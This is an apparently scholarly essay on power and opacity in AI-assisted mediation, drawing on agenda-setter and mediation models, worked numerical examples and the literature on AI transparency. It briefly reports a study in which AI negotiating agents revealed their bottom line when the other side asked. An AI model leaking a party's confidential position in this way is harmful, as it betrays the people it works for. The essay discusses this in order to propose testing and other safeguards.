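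*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) gives a practical test of whether approval is meaningful. The approver must be able to inspect the evidence and any objections, ask for further checks, and have real power to override the recommendation or refer it to someone else. A mediator who sees only a finished draft and an "approve" button can't inspect the evidence or ask for checks, even if they can override the draft or refer it.

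### The power to propose

A proposer can have power even when everyone understands the proposal. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models a single proposer who offers voters one option, which they can accept or reject to keep what they have. The model uses a majority vote but is easy to adapt to mediation, where both parties must consent.

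In the port talks, the parties might be negotiating what share of the port's revenue to put into a joint fund. Without a deal there is no fund, so the share is 0. One party's ideal share is 0.3 and the other's is 0.5, and each prefers whatever is closer to its ideal. A party therefore accepts a share x if

|x − ideal| ≤ |0 − ideal|.

The first party accepts anything from 0 to 0.6, and the second anything from 0 to 1, so both accept any share up to 0.6. A proposer who wants 0.9 will propose 0.6 and get it, while one who wants 0.2 will propose and get 0.2. The outcome therefore depends on who proposes, even though in both cases the parties freely consent to a deal no worse for them than having none.

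Both parties would agree on how to improve either deal. At 0.6, each would prefer 0.5, and at 0.2, each would prefer 0.3. They are stuck with the worse deal only because the model doesn't allow counter-proposals. If they could jointly amend the draft, the proposer who wants 0.9 could get no more than 0.5, and the one who wants 0.2 would have to accept at least 0.3. The proposer would then control a range of 0.2 instead of 0.4.

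The example also assumes that there is only one issue, that the parties know what they want, and that no later offer will follow if they refuse. It assumes too that the proposer knows exactly what each party will accept, and that an indifferent party says yes. Rosenthal (2012) admits in *The Setter Model* that the original model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics. Mediation usually breaks at least one of these assumptions, since parties can ask for changes and mediators can offer several options. The model fits best when a deadline is close, when a single draft took weeks to prepare, or when an unrepresented party doesn't realise it can suggest alternatives.

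Ji makes the related argument that, in important personal decisions, an AI system can exercise authority by shaping the options before the person chooses, so that the person feels free and meets no resistance. In the port example, the proposer's advantage comes entirely from deciding which share the parties will consider, and nobody deceives or threatens either of them.

This example weakens the link between opacity and power, because the parties understand the proposal perfectly and the proposer would have the same power without AI. But opacity can make the problem worse in two ways. If an AI system chose the draft from many candidates, the parties may not know that one closer to both their ideals was available. And if the system has estimated what each party would accept, the person who sees the estimates can propose something near the limit of what a party would accept without risking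 a refusal. The parties can't tell whether such a proposal came from a fair compromise or from a calculation of how far they could be pushed.

### Refusal and rival models

The right to refuse is the parties' main protection against a bad proposal. In the port example, it stops the proposer from imposing 0.9. But refusal only protects a party from a deal worse than no deal, so its value depends on what happens if the talks fail. If an existing agreement already gave the fund a share of 0.2, the first party would accept only 0.2 to 0.4, and the proposer who wants 0.9 would get 0.4 instead of 0.6. In a deposit dispute, the company can usually wait, but a tenant who needs the money for next month's rent often can't, and so has less protection against the same proposal.

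A party can also run its own model and question it about every draft, so it doesn't depend on the mediator's system for counter-proposals. In November 2026, Vladimir Putin's envoy Kirill Dmitriev told a conference in Moscow that AI was an important tool for negotiating a peace deal with Ukraine. According to 24 Канал's *Перемовник Путіна Дмитрієв заявив, що радиться із ШІ щодо мирної угоди* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, Dmitriev gave the example of asking AI how the agreement could better reflect Russia's position. He didn't name the models, and there is no evidence of what difference they made.

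Parties can consult their own AI models, but this only partly weakens the designer's power. A party's model doesn't have what the other side said in confidence, so it can suggest a different proposal but can't check the original. If both sides rent models from the same vendor, both may get advice with the same slant. Parties also differ in how well they can use these tools. A government can hire people to test instructions, while an elderly parent in a family dispute may paste the draft into a free chatbot and accept the answer.

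### Influence without control

The most serious objection to the argument is that designers don't understand the inference either. No one reports having told the AI facilitators in Parisi's experiment to take money away from a women's charity, and the researchers found the shift only afterwards. If power means moving an outcome in a chosen direction, the shift wasn't an exercise of power, even though the choice of facilitator affected where real donations went.

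Designers often choose settings without knowing what effects those settings will have. In *Exploring AI-Supported Disciplinary Mediation in Student Project Teams' Text-Based Communication*, Cheng, Chung and colleagues (2026) tested a program that mediated between students with different roles in a project. A language model scored recent messages from 0 to 1 for two kinds of tension. If either score reached 0.7, the program paused the group discussion and questioned the members privately. The researchers say they hadn't calibrated this threshold. Setting it at 0.6 or 0.8 could have changed when the program interrupted and whose point it cut off, but the researchers had no way of using that effect to favour anyone.

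Aghion and Tirole's model also fits less well here. The subordinate in their model knows the options and prefers one of them, but a vendor usually doesn't know the dispute exists, and a language model has no career interests. Park applies their distinction to AI and argues that a system can acquire real authority by determining which options managers consider, even while managers keep the right to sign off. But here the mediator seems to have lost control without anyone else necessarily gaining it. A party may find no comfort in learning that the system weakened its position by accident, but an accident calls for better testing, whereas deliberate steering calls for limits on what designers may do.

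However, people can gain control without understanding the inference, by trying many versions and keeping the one they like. This is how Baumann and colleagues could find settings that reversed a true result. They didn't need to know why a particular wording worked. An approver who can ask for new drafts can do something similar. If one draft in ten happens to favour a particular side, the chance of getting at least one such draft in 20 attempts is

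1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%.

The approver can then show the parties that draft and delete the other 19. The model wrote every word, and its instructions may be neutral, so an auditor who looked only at the instructions and the chosen draft would find nothing wrong. Baumann and colleagues similarly warn that it is almost impossible to tell an honest analysis from a manipulated one afterwards.

Someone's power over an opaque system depends largely on whether they can see results before fixing the settings, discard the results they don't want, and hide that they did this. A vendor can do this across thousands of test conversations, but not with the facts of a particular dispute. A pipeline designer who also works on the case can do it with the actual notes. An approver who must accept or reject a single draft has only the power to block it, and blocking it leaves the parties where they were.

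### The people who explain the results

Hirblinger argues that people who explain and interpret an AI system's results for others will also become influential. In the Yemen project, for example, people had to name the topics and interpret the heat maps. If a data scientist reads a red tile as a sign that two parties are too far apart on an issue, the mediator may leave that issue until the end of the talks.

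Opacity gives interpreters this power, but measures to reduce opacity can also increase their power. Publishing a model's weights or producing a graph of its internal features mostly helps people who can read them. If only one side employs such an expert, that side will be better at finding faults in unfavourable outputs. Hirblinger expects more transparency to make peacemaking more democratic on the whole, but only if the people affected have considerable digital skills. He also notes that organisations often explain AI systems to increase public trust, which may give interpreters a reason to choose reassuring explanations.

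An AI system can also act as an interpreter, and people may see it as neutral. The 12 students in the experiment by Cheng and colleagues described the program that summarised their disagreement as a secretary, a listener or a moderator. Several wanted a future version to advise them, but the group also worried about neutrality and about who would be responsible for the decision. The sample is tiny and the disagreement was scripted, but parties in mediation might similarly be more wary of an AI that recommends a settlement than of one that summarises, even though a summary can favour one side just as much.

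### Ways to share control

Designers and approvers can gain power by trying many settings and keeping the result they want. The parties could limit this power by agreeing on the model, the instructions, the number of runs and a rule for choosing among the drafts before anyone has seen the results. Hirblinger proposes that representatives of the parties help design and use the system, or at least be able to retrace its operations. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register their settings in advance and report every combination they tried. In a mediation, the mediator would also keep the discarded drafts.

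Committing to a method in advance isn't enough if someone has already tried it in secret. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that anyone can run a released model on the data first and register the method afterwards. The paper proposes committing to a method before the next model exists. Mediators in a long peace process could do the same by fixing the instructions now and running them on a model that comes out next month, but nobody could test that model before the parties agreed to use it. For most disputes, it would be simpler to have a neutral person run the agreed method once.

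The parties could answer some questions without the model. Baumann and colleagues found that with just 100 labels made by people, researchers wrongly reported an effect about 10% of the time, compared with 30% to 40% when they mixed human and AI labels without a statistical correction. At two minutes a remark, one person from each side could label 100 remarks together in a little over three hours, though they might still miss small but real differences.

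When the parties can't agree on one method, the mediator could run each side's preferred model and instructions on the same confidential notes and show both sides the two charts, but not the notes. *Two Wrongs, No Right* recommends comparing at least two such combinations before drawing conclusions about how common an opinion is. If both charts put opposition to a clause at around 60%, neither side can easily blame the settings. If one gives 37% and the other 54%, the parties know not to rely on either. Each side would have a reason to search for favourable settings, so both should submit their settings before seeing any results and get only one attempt.

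An auditor whom both sides accept could help parties that don't have the time or skill to examine a method. Lupia (1992) analysed referendums in which voters know more about the existing situation than about the proposal and aren't sure what the proposer wants. In that analysis, credible endorsements can save voters from having to study everything themselves. In mediation, an auditor could rerun the analysis, read the discarded drafts and tell both sides whether the mediator had followed the agreed method. This would make the parties more likely to be informed, which limits a subordinate's real authority in Aghion and Tirole's model. But the auditor would also become a powerful interpreter, and if the mediator pays for the audit and might hire the auditor again, the parties have reason to ask how independent the auditor is.

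The value of requiring both sides' approval depends on what they approve. Aghion and Tirole note that when several superiors with different interests can each veto a proposal, each may have more reason to become informed. They also warn that in more collegial arrangements a subordinate may be able to play the superiors against each other. In the port example, both parties can already veto the final deal and the proposer can still choose between 0.2 and 0.6, so requiring both to sign the finished text would change nothing.

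Joint approval is more effective if it comes earlier. Each party could approve the summary of its own position before the system drafts anything, and both could approve the list of options before anyone chooses among them. The right to amend a draft together is probably the easiest safeguard to adopt, because it requires no expert and no access to the model. In the port example, it would halve the range that the proposer controls. It works only if the parties discuss the draft with each other. The mediator has to arrange that discussion, and a chatbot that keeps each party's comments private can easily prevent it.

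Few of these measures are worth their cost in a dispute over a $500 deposit. For disputes that small, the vendor or the mediation provider would have to test the system across many cases and publish the results, including how often each side accepted a proposal and how the average settlement changed after an update. A tenants' association could use those figures to check whether the system usually proposes less than tenants get without it, although they wouldn't show an individual tenant why it proposed $300.

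## Whether the opacity of human mediators changes the argument

A human mediator's reasoning is opaque too. Nobody can directly check why a mediator began the talks with the port rather than the prisoners, or why a draft gives one side 55% rather than 50%. The mediator may not know either, since experienced people often act on a hunch and find the reasons afterwards. Mediators also keep secrets, and Hirblinger observes that their power comes as much from what they withhold as from what they know. Parties know this and hire mediators anyway. Objecting to a program because it is opaque therefore seems inconsistent, and the worry about designers' power seems to repeat an old complaint about mediators.

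### How a mediator's secrecy can prevent a war

A mediator's secrecy can even help the parties. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) shows mathematically that a mediator who doesn't pass on everything can lower the chance of war. In the model, two sides dispute something of fixed value, and war would destroy part of it. Each side is either strong or weak, and only that side knows which.

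Suppose, with invented numbers, that two sides dispute a territory worth 100 points and that war would destroy 20 of them. Equally strong sides would get 40 each from a war, while a strong side would get 60 against a weak side, which would get 20. Each side has a 40% chance of being strong. If each knew the other's strength, they could always find a split that both prefer to war, but a weak side gains by claiming to be strong. When the sides exchange no information, even the best arrangement leads to war 40% of the time.

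The mediator asks each side in private whether it is strong, then follows a rule that both sides know:

- If both say they are weak, propose 50–50.
- If only one says it is strong, propose 60–40 in its favour three times in four, and 50–50 the fourth time.
- If both say they are strong, propose 50–50 in 37.5% of cases and otherwise give up, which leads to war.

The threat that the mediator will give up discourages a weak side from claiming to be strong. The lie may get it a better share, but if its opponent really is strong, it risks a war that would leave it with 20 points. With these numbers, the weak side can expect 47 points whether it lies or not, so it has no reason to lie.

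The occasional 50–50 proposal to an unequal pair depends on secrecy. A strong side that knew its opponent was weak would refuse, because war would bring 60. But it can't tell whether the proposal means a weak opponent (0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15) or a strong one (0.4 × 0.375 = 0.15). Since these are equally likely, it can expect to get from war

0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 40 = 50,

and may as well accept. These proposals make it less profitable to claim strength, so the mediator doesn't have to give up as often. War breaks out in 10% of cases. If the two sides told each other the truth directly, a strong side would never settle for 50 against a weak one, and the best they could achieve is 13.3%. An arbitrator with the power to impose a settlement couldn't do better than the mediator's 10%.

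The model assumes a mediator who favours neither side and will give up when the rule requires it. Without that commitment, mediation in the model is no better than direct talks. In *Which Side Are You On?*, Kydd (2003) had already criticised earlier models of this kind because their mediator is "really an automaton", while a real mediator who wants peace would keep trying. A computer program might keep the commitment to give up better than a person, but only if it followed a rule as short and public as this one.

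Kydd's model concerns what a mediator has learned about one side from other sources. A neutral mediator who only wants peace has a reason to tell each side that its opponent will fight, whether or not this is true, because a frightened side makes concessions. Neither side should therefore believe the warning. A mediator who shares a party's aims is more credible because they would prefer that the party concede nothing, so they have little reason to exaggerate the danger.

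Kydd illustrates this with two warnings. In 1982 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, sent word to Argentina's ruler, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. Galtieri replied, "The British won't fight." The warning was true, but Haig sympathised with Britain. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade while Russian officials were warning Serbia to take the threat of a NATO ground attack seriously, and Serbia, which regarded Russia as a friend, accepted NATO's terms. Serbia had also endured weeks of bombing, so the case is a weak test of Kydd's argument. In Kydd's model, a mediator who is too biased also loses credibility. *Biased Mediation*, a later model, similarly finds that biased mediators can be as effective as neutral ones, and that parties accept them if the bias isn't too great.

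### Secret statements and opaque methods

These models support secrecy about what a party said, but not about how the mediator arrives at a proposal. In Hörner and colleagues' model, the strong side accepts 50–50 because it knows the rule and can work out the odds. Suppose instead that a language model makes the proposals, and the strong side suspects that it proposes 50–50 to half of all unequal pairs instead of a quarter. The strong side would then put the chance of a weak opponent at two in three, value war at about 53 points, and refuse. Kydd's argument also requires the parties to know whose side the mediator is on, so a hidden bias would not make a system credible.

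Parties also agree to confidentiality in advance, and each benefits from it when its turn comes to speak. A human mediator knows what is being kept secret and can ask permission to share it. But when a model softens a party's demand and nobody can tell why, nobody can disclose the reasons, even with permission.

An AI system may also fail to keep secrets it should keep. McLaughlin cites a study of more than 180,000 automated negotiations in which AI agents revealed their bottom line when the other side asked. Those agents were negotiating, not mediating, but a chatbot that talks privately to both sides has each side's bottom line, so its designers should test whether either party can get it to reveal the other's.

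Still, few human mediators publish a rule for turning what they hear into proposals, so the distinction between secrecy and opacity answers only half of the objection.

### The dispute over a double standard

*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) argues that critics ask for more transparency from machines than any person could provide. The reasons judges give may not be what moved them, and research suggests that hostile publicity sways judges about as much as jurors. Judges can say how much weight they gave each factor, but not how their brains arrived at those weights. Appeal courts rarely overturn a judge's view of whether a witness was credible. Human reasons are still useful to people because they are short and refer to beliefs and aims. Zerilli and colleagues would ask for similar explanations from machines, such as which factors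 counted, how much, and what would have changed the result. They would set the standard of transparency by the stakes of the decision, whether a person or a machine makes it.

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, give two arguments for holding machines to a higher standard. One is that people can inspect and change a program's design far more easily than a brain's, so they bear more responsibility for it. On Lion Air Flight 610, a faulty sensor misled the Boeing 737 Max's automatic stability system, which pushed the nose down, and the crash killed 189 people. The engineers had to fix the system's heavy reliance on one sensor, a flaw that is left out if one says only that the system "believed" the plane was climbing.

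They also argue that some systems have no reasons that people could recognise. A network that detects dogs in photographs may rely on an arithmetical combination of pixel values that matches no human concept. An explanation in everyday terms is then only an approximation, and nobody can check whether it is faithful.

The design argument applies well to mediation. If an instruction to use neutral language makes an AI system soften a party's deadlines, the designer can delete the instruction in a minute, while a human mediator with the same habit might need years to lose it. The argument about unrecognisable reasons is harder to apply, because language models work with words and researchers can recognise some of what happens inside them. But researchers recognise too little of the computation to reliably explain why a model wrote a particular sentence.

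Hill makes a different objection in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*. Even if people and machines are equally opaque, human opacity is fairly stable and similar from person to person, while AI systems vary widely and change fast. Hill worries that they could discriminate in new ways that people wouldn't think to look for. A party can guess that a mediator who keeps checking the clock wants to finish, but probably wouldn't guess that a model tends to miss conditions that appear late in a long file. This seems to be the strongest reply to Zerilli and colleagues, though it should weaken as people gain experience with a particular model, at least until that model is updated.

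Judging human and AI mediators by the stakes could also mean holding the humans to a stricter standard. Zerilli and colleagues distinguish accreditation, which is based on qualifications, from regular performance checks, which they want for high-stakes decisions. A mediator's accreditation is little evidence of how a particular mediation went, and confidentiality makes that hard for anyone else to review. On their principle, an envoy in a civil war should face more scrutiny than a chatbot that handles disputes over deposits.

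### Reliability in place of understanding

Another defence of opaque systems is that people don't need to understand a method that demonstrably works. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, argues that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, as it often is in medicine, producing good results and verifying them can matter more than explaining them. The philosophers Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma (2021) argue that a reliable process gives people good reason to believe its results even if they can't follow how it works, but that this alone doesn't justify a doctor in acting on those results.

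Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) reply in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* that the benefits of medical AI depend on how doctors and patients interpret its outputs, so a slightly less accurate system may do more good if they understand it. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* adds that even approximate explanations can make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate.

Reliability is much harder to establish in mediation. A researcher can count settlements, but a mediator can raise the settlement rate by pushing weak parties into bad deals. McLaughlin points out that settlement rates alone can't show whether AI mediation works if agreements last partly because people felt heard. Whether an agreement lasts is a better measure, but finding out takes years.

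Suppose that half of all agreements normally last five years and an AI tool raises this to 60%. For an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level, each of two groups would need about

n = 7.84 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² ≈ 384 agreements.

That makes nearly 770 agreements, and the researchers would have to wait five years after the last one. By then the vendor would have replaced the model several times. A company that mediates small deposit disputes might find 770 cases in a few weeks and learn within a month whether the tenants had received their money, but nobody could find 770 comparable civil wars. Hirblinger notes that armed conflicts differ, that they change during the talks, and that the parties often disagree about what caused them. Data from past conflicts may therefore be a poor guide to the next one.

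Human mediators can't meet this standard either. An envoy may have a fine reputation after three successful peace agreements, but three cases are too few to show reliability. There is also little research comparing AI with trained mediators, so the evidence on reliability doesn't yet favour either for large disputes.

The argument works better for individual tasks that people can test on hundreds of documents, such as keeping every deadline in a summary. Blackman, in a review of the medical debate, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act on their own, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. A similar distinction in mediation would separate a tool that prepares a chronology for a mediator from a chatbot that runs the whole process.

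### Where a person and a program differ

A party can ask a mediator why a draft favours the other side. The answer may be a rationalisation, but the mediator has to stand by it for the rest of the talks. Few parties ask, though. Garcia, Vise and Whitaker (2002), in *Disputing Neutrality*, report that people who think a mediator is biased rarely tell the mediator, and very rarely during the hearing. They could study a complaint of bias, in a small-claims case, only because it happened by chance while they were filming. An auditor can test a program by rerunning a case with the parties' names swapped, but a human mediator would remember the first version.

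Unlike a program, a mediator can lose work, reputation or accreditation through misconduct. Zerilli and colleagues answer that only people need such penalties, because machines don't face temptations. This overlooks the company that sells the program, which may earn more if it can advertise a high settlement rate. A post on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law blog, recommends holding public authorities to the existing human standard of explanation when AI supports their decisions. The authority then remains fully responsible and must answer questions in ordinary language. Mediators who adopt AI drafts could accept the same duty, which would discourage them from using drafts they can't defend.

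Parties who lose confidence in a human mediator can often ask for another, although a court or a powerful government may limit the choice. The new mediator may need months to win their trust. Replacing an AI program can take minutes, but the parties may not know which model wrote a draft, and two products with different names may use the same model.

An error also spreads further through a widely used tool than through one mediator. Suppose a mediator's slight sympathy for landlords costs tenants an average of $20 in each of 50 disputes a year, or $1,000. If 200 mediators with the same caseload rely on a tool with that slant, it costs tenants $200,000 a year. The biases of 200 mediators working without the tool would partly cancel out, unless they shared the same prejudice. Zerilli and colleagues reply that some people's decisions, such as those of a supreme court, also reach very far, and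 that anyone with such reach should face stricter scrutiny. That is reasonable, but it implies that a widely used tool should face stricter scrutiny than a single mediator. Repetition does make the slant easier to find, since a $20 difference is much clearer in 10,000 cases than in 50, and the designer can then correct it everywhere at once.

People outside the room shape human mediators too, through their training, employers and governments. The parties can often learn about these influences, as Serbia knew about Russia's loyalties. They can't easily learn how a vendor trained a model to rank shareholders against customers, and an update may change the ranking between two sessions. This is the most important difference for the claim about power. A mediator's private judgement gives power to someone the parties have met and can usually refuse to work with. An opaque tool can transfer some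 of that power to people they have never heard of, in addition to the power anyone who drafts a proposal already has.

### What AI may reveal about the mediator

Hirblinger suggests that working with AI may make human mediators' reasoning more transparent and reproducible, because they will have to share their knowledge with the system and express it more formally. For example, to get a useful draft, a mediator might type that one side cares more about foreign monitors than about dates and will probably give way by Friday. The mediator might otherwise have kept that judgement private. Once it is written down, an auditor could compare it with the notes and check whether the mediator had treated the other side's deadlines in the same way.

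Hirblinger thinks many mediators may not want this, since peacemaking still depends on informal knowledge and conversation. The parties may also hesitate to reveal how they really think to a system that analyses their positions. Their caution is understandable, because a record of the mediator's guesses about who will give way would be valuable to the other side, and a leak could end the talks.

A mediator who fears a leak may use the system for routine drafting and keep the delicate judgements out of it. The record would then look complete but omit the most important decisions. The parties could reduce this risk by agreeing at the start that only an auditor they both accept may read the record, and only after the talks have ended. The mediator would still have to trust the auditor and the company that stores the record.
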